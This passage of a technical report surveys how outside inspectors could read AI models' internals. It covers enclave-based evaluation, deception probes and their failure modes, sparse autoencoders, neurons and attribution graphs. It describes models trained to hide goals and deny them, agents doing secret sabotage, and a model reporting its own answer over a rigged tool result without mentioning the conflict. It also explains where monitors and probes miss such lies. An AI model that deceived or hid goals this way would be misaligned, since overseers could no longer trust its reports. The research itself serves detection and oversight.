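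The proposal calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready" but says someone still has to build and test the instrumentation layer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives a less optimistic assessment, describing a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Both can be right, because suitable chips are on sale but the agenda lists common attestation formats, key management and monitoring tools as work still to be done.

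### What has been built

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried a very similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report that the prototype ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs. The prototype used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations as each layer runs. Pour Demain's full design also covers steering, input gradients, and which of the model's specialised sub-networks process each token.

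Confidential computing made these runs 33–38% slower, compared with about 5–7% in ordinary use, mostly because of how the tool works. Normally the processor sends the GPU one instruction per token to replay a recorded sequence of operations. The tool has to switch this off, so the processor sends hundreds of separate instructions instead, each over an encrypted link.

The percentages don't include the time added by the recording itself. In one set of measurements, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Reading activations securely therefore took almost five times as long as ordinary use. An inspector could probably accept that delay for a few thousand prompts, but a developer couldn't run its public service this way.

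The main test on a closed model was a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators couldn't see the weights of a Gemini Flash Lite model and Google couldn't see the test prompts. AVERI, one of the evaluators, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks.

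The paper by Trask and colleagues, many of them Google employees, describes where the pilot fell short of its design. Each side was supposed to be able to hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only approved operations that can't send data out. Google's model depended on proprietary code that didn't meet this condition, so nobody could check all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system from source. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to a considerable extent, which attestation is meant to avoid.

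Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves at 2.2 times the usual cost on a CPU. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

The Gemini pilot tested a closed model but looked only at its outputs. Pour Demain's prototype read internal states but used an open model, so no developer's secrets were at risk. An outside inspection of a closed model's activations in an enclave would have to read internal states while protecting the developer's secrets. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now greater obstacles to secure evaluation than computing overhead. A tool that reads activations would give both sides more code to review.

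## Testing for a known property with probes

An inspector who can record a model's activations can test them for one chosen property, such as whether the model is stating something it believes to be false. The usual tool is a probe, and building one takes seven steps:

1. Define the property narrowly enough to label. "The reply contains a statement the model believes to be false" is easier to apply than "the model is deceptive".
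2. Collect examples with and without the property that are otherwise as similar as possible.
3. Run the model on every example and record its activations.
4. Choose a layer, often one near the middle, and a token position. The position can be the last token of the reply, an average over the whole reply, or the model's answer to a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?"
5. Fit the classifier to some of the examples.
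6. Set a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. A common choice is the score that only 1% of ordinary honest replies exceed.
7. Test the probe on data of a different kind that played no part in the earlier steps.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give formulas for the two simplest classifiers. A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activation of the honest replies from that of the lies, and scores a new activation h along the resulting direction:

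w = μ(lies) − μ(honest), score = w·h

Logistic regression turns a similar score into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses w and b to minimise −Σ[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply, and p is the predicted probability of a lie. This loss grows quickly when the probe gives the wrong label a probability near 1.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Two honest replies give (1, 1) and (3, 1), and two lies give (2, 3) and (4, 3). The averages are (2, 1) and (3, 3), and the difference between them is w = (1, 2). The honest replies score 3 and 5, the lies score 8 and 10, and the threshold halfway between the two average scores is 6.5. A logistic regression probe, with enough training, relies almost entirely on the second number, because that number separates these examples by itself. With w = (0, 2) and b = −4, for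 example, the probe gives each honest reply a 0.12 probability of being a lie and each lie a probability of 0.88.

The two probes can disagree about a new reply. For the activation (5, 1.5), the difference-of-means score is 8, above the threshold, but the logistic probe gives a probability of only 0.27. Which probe is right depends on whether the first number is related to lying. It may only be higher in the lies the inspector collected, perhaps because they were about a different topic from the truthful replies.

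### Apollo Research's probe and Liars' Bench

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research's 2025 study *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The researchers put an instruction to be honest or dishonest before each of a set of true statements and trained logistic regression on the activations. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains, they then tested the probe where models deceived spontaneously. In one scenario, a model playing a trading bot can trade on an insider tip and then hide this from its boss.

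The study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026) and found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, when it should have used each reply's average score. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. An inspector should check how a threshold was set before relying on a detection rate.

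Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its settings to test a logistic probe trained on other lies. For comparison, they trained a new probe for each setting on half of its examples and tested it on the other half. The table gives the AUROC for a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

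| What the model does | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribes itself, as instructed | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong option on a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The high scores in the last column show that lies can be distinguished from honest replies by their activations in every setting. (These probes had the advantage of reading the activations at a follow-up question.) But the direction that works for one kind of lie may be useless or even reversed for another. An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually ranked honest replies above lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but an inspector with no examples of that kind of lie would have no reason to reverse them.

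Two other studies of open models found similar results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the scores of probes for different types of deception were sometimes positively correlated, sometimes negatively, and sometimes not at all. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.28 for a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie and tested on more ordinary falsehoods, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. This suggests that a general direction may exist but narrow training data doesn't reveal it. That explanation is also consistent with the sharp drop Goyal and colleagues found on new kinds of lie.

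### What a probe may learn instead

A probe learns whatever best separates its two sets of examples, which may be topic, style or the instruction to lie. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography and then separated lies from honest answers about science and history perfectly, with a score of 1.000. But every lie followed a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so a search for the word "fiction" would have worked just as well.

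von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this problem in eight published probes. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but the system prompt alone would have been enough to do that. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

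They also built a test in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct reply is "(13)", in the wrong brackets, and the false reply is "[11]", in the right ones. A probe that tracks truth should still prefer the first. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth disobeys an instruction |
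|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions (Apollo Research) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired true and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three probes appear to treat obedience as a sign of honesty. The last probe was trained on examples in which the true answer broke an instruction, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its 0.98 under the same role-play prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other confounds probably remain, because on a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones but only 0.17 under the role-play prompt.

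An inspector can use several controls to check for such problems. Held-out settings should change how the lie comes about as well as its topic. *Rift* reports perfect scores on settings where only the topic changed, and acknowledges that the probe may have learned the form of the prompts. Matched prompts, like the shared role-play prompt, remove differences that come before the reply. A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples without activations. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's score gives no evidence that the activations added anything.

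Another control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. A layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per position, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 examples perfectly, including a random one. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5 on new examples. If it reliably scores 0.6, something in the procedure is inflating the result. For instance, the researchers may have picked the best of 80 layers by looking at the test data. But shuffling can't reveal a confound like the one in *Rift*, because it breaks the label's link to the style of the prompt as well as its link to the property being tested.

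Passing all these controls would show that the activations contain the property, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

### Probes compared with readers of text

A probe is worth the extra access only if it finds something that a reader of the transcript would miss. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, argues for probes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. Its researchers trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having any hidden goal. The model kept denying it under aggressive questioning and confessed only when given a password, so a monitor that reads only the denials has little evidence of the goal.

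The first large comparison was discouraging for probes. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as their belief about the user's gender. They measured each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. A probe built by Apollo Research's method scored 0.85 when ordinary models lied on instruction, but only 0.52 on the 13 trained models. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

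Part of the problem was probably that the threshold had been set on ordinary conversations and was in the wrong place for these models. The Apollo-style probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, well above guessing.

FAR.AI's later results are much better. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, which they believe is the largest dataset of its kind. They trained probes on about 153,000 of these, and some of the probes read several layers and many tokens at once. They then tested the probes on AI agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

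On one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model. The text monitors were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the results don't show that probes beat a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The researchers also used the test data to set each threshold, which someone inspecting a new model could not do.

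Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on lies that cannot be detected from a transcript. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. Another model could truthfully give the same denial. When the system prompt said the user was a business customer, a probe separated the model's false denials from its honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The model may not "believe" it has the goal in that context, but an inspector who questioned it as a free user would still have missed the goal.

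Reading activations may not have been necessary. Across eight models with hidden goals, the main probe's median AUROC was 0.908. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave 0.913, and this method requires only grey-box access.

### Probes on production models

The clearest reports of probes in commercial use concern misuse by customers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Security experts labelled many of the examples by reading them, which is much easier than establishing what a model believes.

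The most serious failure was on long prompts, where a probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the hidden attacks. If ten neighbouring harmful tokens score 5 and the other 990 tokens score 0, the average is 0.05. A probe that took the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would still give 5. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected works roughly this way and missed 3% of these attacks.

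That probe had an overall error of 2.6%, on a measure weighted mainly to penalize blocking harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same prompts as text, had an error of 2.0% but cost more than 10,000 times as much. The best arrangement used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

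*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a newer probe that scores every token while the model is still writing. Its training data include real deployment traffic as well as synthetic attacks. The paper still lists accuracy, running costs and the difficulty of pinpointing the harmful part as obstacles to wide use.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe can be wrong in almost all of its alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies, wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and monitors a model that lies once in 10,000 replies. In a million replies there are 100 lies, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest replies, or 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, which is about 0.9%. In general:

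share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is the share of lies caught, f is the false-positive rate and p is how often the model lies.

An inspector also couldn't tell from the total number of alarms whether the model ever lied. A model that never lied would produce about 10,000 alarms, give or take 100 by chance, so the extra 94 would go unnoticed. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an inspector would need to test about 30,000 honest replies with no false alarms.

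A second check makes the alarms more reliable if its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If a reviewer confirms 90% of the real lies and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about 86 lies and 100 honest replies remain, so 46% of the confirmed alarms are right. In practice, the same unusual replies may mislead both the probe and the reviewer, in which case more false alarms would remain.

The inspector can also use the probe where lies are more likely. If an inspector asks the model about a suspected goal and 10% of its denials are false, 91% of the same probe's alarms are correct. Probes may therefore be more useful for targeted questioning than for searching ordinary traffic, provided their error rates are no higher in the new setting.

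### Finding examples of real lies

All these error rates are valid only if the lies were labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to achieve something by creating a false belief.

A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model in a dramatic scenario may be writing fiction. When a test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, with a breach to hide from the President, its reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The definition used by von Klinski and colleagues still counts a false statement made in character as a lie, because it contradicts what the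 model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone looking for intent to deceive could reasonably disagree, and would then judge the same probes differently.

Researchers often determine what a model believes by asking it the same question in a neutral setting, but the prompt used to make the model lie may also change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

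Labels can also contain ordinary mistakes. Cooney and colleagues used an automated reviewer to check the Llama examples in the Liars' Bench setting about hazardous multiple-choice questions. The reviewer disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The researchers are unsure how much this affected published results.

One workaround is to train the probe on falsehoods that the transcript exposes, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. Most of the training data in *Telling FIBS* are like this, and the labels have an estimated error rate of only 0.74%. But a reader could catch these lies without a probe, so the data's value depends on whether the probe also detects lies that the transcript doesn't expose.

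Another approach is to train a model to hold a hidden belief and then look for signs of it in the model's answers to indirect questions. Cooney and colleagues asked their models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form can reveal the speaker's gender. A model that had learned the user was a woman used the feminine form, "je suis allée", but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Across such indirect questions, the models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained belief 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the models held the belief, but it doesn't prove that the belief was active during any particular denial.

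Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is circular. To certify a lie, researchers need some other way of learning what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The certified examples may therefore be easier to detect than the lies an inspector most needs to find, and a probe's error rate on them may be lower than its error rate on a model that hides its beliefs everywhere.

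## Finding internal features and mechanisms

A probe can find only a property that the inspector has already thought of. Suppose a company's model favours one supplier's products because of a quirk in its training data. An inspector who doesn't suspect this won't collect the labelled examples needed to train a probe for it. The inspector can instead split the model's activations into parts, work out what each part represents, and look through the parts for anything unexpected.

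Neurons are the natural parts to start with. Each feed-forward step contains thousands of them, and each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream. In many current models that number is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream at one position, and g and u are the neuron's weights. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed by training. If g·x is 4 and u·x is −2, then a is about −7.9, so the neuron subtracts about 7.9 times w. If g·x is −4 instead, a is about 0.14, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

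### Why researchers turned away from single neurons

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example, in the image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. As Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

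The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

cats (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87), violins (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is active for all three concepts, so studying it alone shows a mixture of them. The network can still distinguish them by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction. A car at strength 2 gives the activation (−1, 1.73), which scores 2 for cars and −1 for each of the others. But if all three concepts appear at equal strength, their activations cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

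Polysemanticity doesn't prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two neurons could represent just two concepts along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. With or without superposition, an inspector would have to look for directions in the activations.

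### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns these directions from large numbers of recorded activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature scores f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W₂ are the feature directions, and there are usually many more of them than numbers in x. The first term of the loss measures how far the rebuilt activation x̂ is from the original. The second penalises the sum of the scores, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

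For the car activation (−1, 1.73), an encoder that had learned the three directions would compute −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU would turn these into the sparse code (0, 2, 0). The decoder would return 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which equals the original apart from rounding. The code (1, 3, 1) would give the same result because the three directions cancel, but with λ at 0.1 its penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.2, so the penalty favours explaining the activation with one concept rather than three.

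The penalty makes scores slightly too low. The loss is lowest when the car score is 1.95 instead of its true value of 2, because the smaller penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the highest scores.

### Labels and gaps

The autoencoder's features come without names, so a person or a language model has to label each one from the passages on which it scores highest, and should test the label on new passages. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* trained an autoencoder on an open model with 8 billion weights and labeled the features automatically.

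Even a network with random weights can yield features that look meaningful, because it passes on structure already in the text. A convincing label for a feature therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. An inspector can check by running the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model and seeing which kinds of feature also appear there.

The autoencoder also leaves out part of each activation. To measure the effect, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones and let the model continue. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the model then usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate applies to the autoencoders of the time, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting worse predictions into an equivalent amount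 of computing power is difficult to get right.

A small drop in performance also doesn't show that an autoencoder has captured most of a model's features. Bushnaq notes that an autoencoder could miss half of them, or even 90%, and still raise the prediction error by only a small fraction. A feature that matters on one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to average reconstruction, so training does little to make the autoencoder include it. An inspector could therefore miss a hidden objective, which may well matter this rarely.

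### The dispute over their value

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tested how well probes recognised harmful intent in users' prompts, comparing ordinary probes with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where the feature-based probes did distinctly worse. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards specific safety problems on which progress can be measured.

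That same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. The release is compatible with the negative results, because those results concerned a property that the researchers had chosen and could label. A probe should do better there, since it is trained to detect that property. The comparison gives little evidence about how well autoencoders reveal things nobody was looking for, which is much harder to measure.

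Anthropic reports uses of the second kind. Its researchers relied partly on sparse autoencoders to find an objective that colleagues had planted in a model, and they use features to check results from other tools. But its interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help safety within 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of incidents. So neither company's main team still treats a complete list of a model's features as its immediate goal.

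### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons. On this account, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. Other mixtures arise when a neuron gradually extends its role, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had two unrelated roles.

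Two studies followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely.

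Whether that neuron has one meaning depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists several tests in use and points out that the same unit can pass one and fail another. The autumn's main results come from three different tests:

| Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does a neuron have one main job? | Yes for roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activity separately; another 7% have two related jobs | Cammarata |
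| Does it add two unrelated concepts at once? | In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases | Shone and Dunlap |
| Does a short description predict when it fires? | 95% accuracy in telling relevant passages from random text | Tigges and colleagues |

Cammarata calls the 90% a rough estimate from preliminary audits. The figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and how one defines "one thing". The neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is also weakly active on other voyages and steam engines.

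The 95% figure is also less impressive for ordinary text than it sounds. If a description wrongly matches 5% of random passages and the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, about 98% of the matches will be false. Tigges and colleagues also have stronger evidence, because their research agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

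Readable neurons are of limited help if an inspector has to read too many of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron per second, reading the labels for one token in the largest model would take about 79 hours.

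The group also found that the Qwen figure leaves out a part of the model that processes every token. With that part included, the model needed 12% of its active neurons, compared with about 8% in the original test. These counts don't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, which the group plans to test separately.

Others doubt how much has changed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture.

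Neurons are convenient for an inspector because they are already part of the model and require no autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as Google DeepMind had found for autoencoder features. But comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An inspector using this method would need to ask for a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared.

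### From features to mechanisms

On the Dallas prompt, features for Texas, capitals and perhaps cowboys might all be active, but a list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. An attribution graph estimates which features caused which others, and which led to the output, on one input.

Ordinary autoencoder features make it hard to trace how one feature affects another through a feed-forward step. Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, and every neuron responds in its own nonlinear way, so the resulting circuit can be too large to read. A transcoder avoids this by learning to imitate the step, predicting its output from the same input through a sparse set of features.

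Lindsey and colleagues used a version of this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works roughly as follows:

1. Build a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the neurons in every feed-forward step. In the version used for Haiku, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Copy its attention patterns into the replacement model, and add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs, so that both give the same answer on this prompt.
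3. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token.
4. Draw an edge from each node to the later nodes it affects. The strength of an edge is the activation of the first node times the weight that connects it to the second.
5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, directly or through other nodes.
6. Group features with similar meanings and read the main paths.
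7. Test the paths in the original model by suppressing or replacing features and checking whether the later features and the answer change as predicted.

Suppose three nodes feed into a feature that makes the model say "Austin". The Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5, so its edge has a strength of 1.5. A feature for naming a capital has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, which gives 0.8. An error term adds 0.2. Texas accounts for 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60% of the total. If the error term contributed 3.0 instead, most of the input would come from something the replacement model does not capture, and the inspector should not trust an explanation based on the Texas feature.

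The final test matters because the error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives the same answer as the original, but not that it uses the same mechanism. On the Dallas prompt, the graph passed this test when Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the California activity and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended to that position.

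The cases Lindsey and colleagues published are successes. Their method produced useful graphs for about one prompt in four, so an inspector with 20 suspicious transcripts could expect useful graphs for about five. A graph with no sign of deception would be weak evidence of honesty, because the relevant feature could be missing from the dictionary or hidden in an error term.

The success rate comes from one small model in 2025, and later work has extended the method without replacing that figure. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations have reproduced and extended the graphs, according to an overview by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath on the platform Neuronpedia. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and traced circuits through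 them directly. Their method needs no replacement model, which removes one source of error. It could also reduce how much an inspector has to read, to only the neurons that affect the answer in question.

### The answer Claude computed before using its tool

Anthropic used an attribution graph on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, while testing it before release. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one transcript in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

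The transcript alone doesn't show whether the model misread the tool's output, recalculated the answer after seeing it, or worked out the answer beforehand and kept it. The output of a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, suggested the last explanation. The researchers then checked it with an attribution graph, in this case using gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the model's final answer.

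The graph contained two competing sources for the answer's last digits. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, before the model called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both positions but more strongly to the earlier one, so the answer ended in 91.

The model did represent the 92, so this was not a simple misreading. We also do not need to assume that it recalculated the answer, because it already had the answer before the tool returned anything. An inspector could test the explanation in two ways. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features on the original problem should make the model more likely to report 492. The model should also rely more on the tool when a problem is too hard for it to solve without one.

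The graph shows where 491 came from, but not why the model gave its own answer more weight or why it didn't mention the conflict. The system prompt may have contributed to the omission, because it described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, although it also told the model to report results accurately. The natural language autoencoder produced references to deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the early calculation.

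### What an outside inspector must bring

Anthropic could make this graph quickly because it already had a trained autoencoder for the model. An outsider would have to train one or ask for the developer's.

Training one takes a lot of computing power. Consider a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per position. An autoencoder with a million features needs 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights for each feature:

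1,000,000 × 2 × 8,192 ≈ 16 billion weights

That is for a single layer. Storing the activations used to train the autoencoder also takes space. At 2 bytes per number, one layer's activations for a billion tokens fill about 16 terabytes, and all 80 layers fill about 1.3 petabytes. The inspector can avoid storing them by training the autoencoder while the model runs, but then the model has to run throughout training. Google DeepMind said that producing Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights, for a family of models the largest of which has 27 billion.

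The choice of text also matters, because an autoencoder learns features only for what its training data contain. Goodfire tried several combinations of data for Llama and found that conversations from a public chat dataset produced the most effective features for chat. An autoencoder trained on web pages might have no good feature for a tool returning a wrong result, because web pages rarely show this happening. The best text would resemble the model's own training data, including its practice conversations and tool use. Developers guard this data closely, but they could run the inspector's training code on it in their own facilities and release only the finished autoencoder.

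Using the developer's autoencoder would save most of this expense, but the inspector would inherit its gaps and labels, and might not know which data the developer had left out. Before relying on it, the inspector should at least measure how well it reconstructs activations on the inspector's own prompts, and test the important labels by intervening in the model.

Using neurons avoids having to train an autoencoder, though someone still has to describe them. It can also expose confidential information, because the vector w that a neuron adds to the residual stream is part of the model's weights. An inspector who could download that vector for every neuron would have a large part of the model. A developer might therefore agree to neuron-based inspection only if the analysis runs on the developer's own servers and returns descriptions and scores.

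## Translating internal states into words

Features and attribution graphs give an inspector short labels, which the inspector still has to combine into an explanation. A description in ordinary sentences would be easier to use. An inspector can get one from the model's own reports, from an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), or from a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation without needing a question. All three can produce fluent text that is wrong, so much of the research is about how to tell which statements to believe.

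### What models report about themselves

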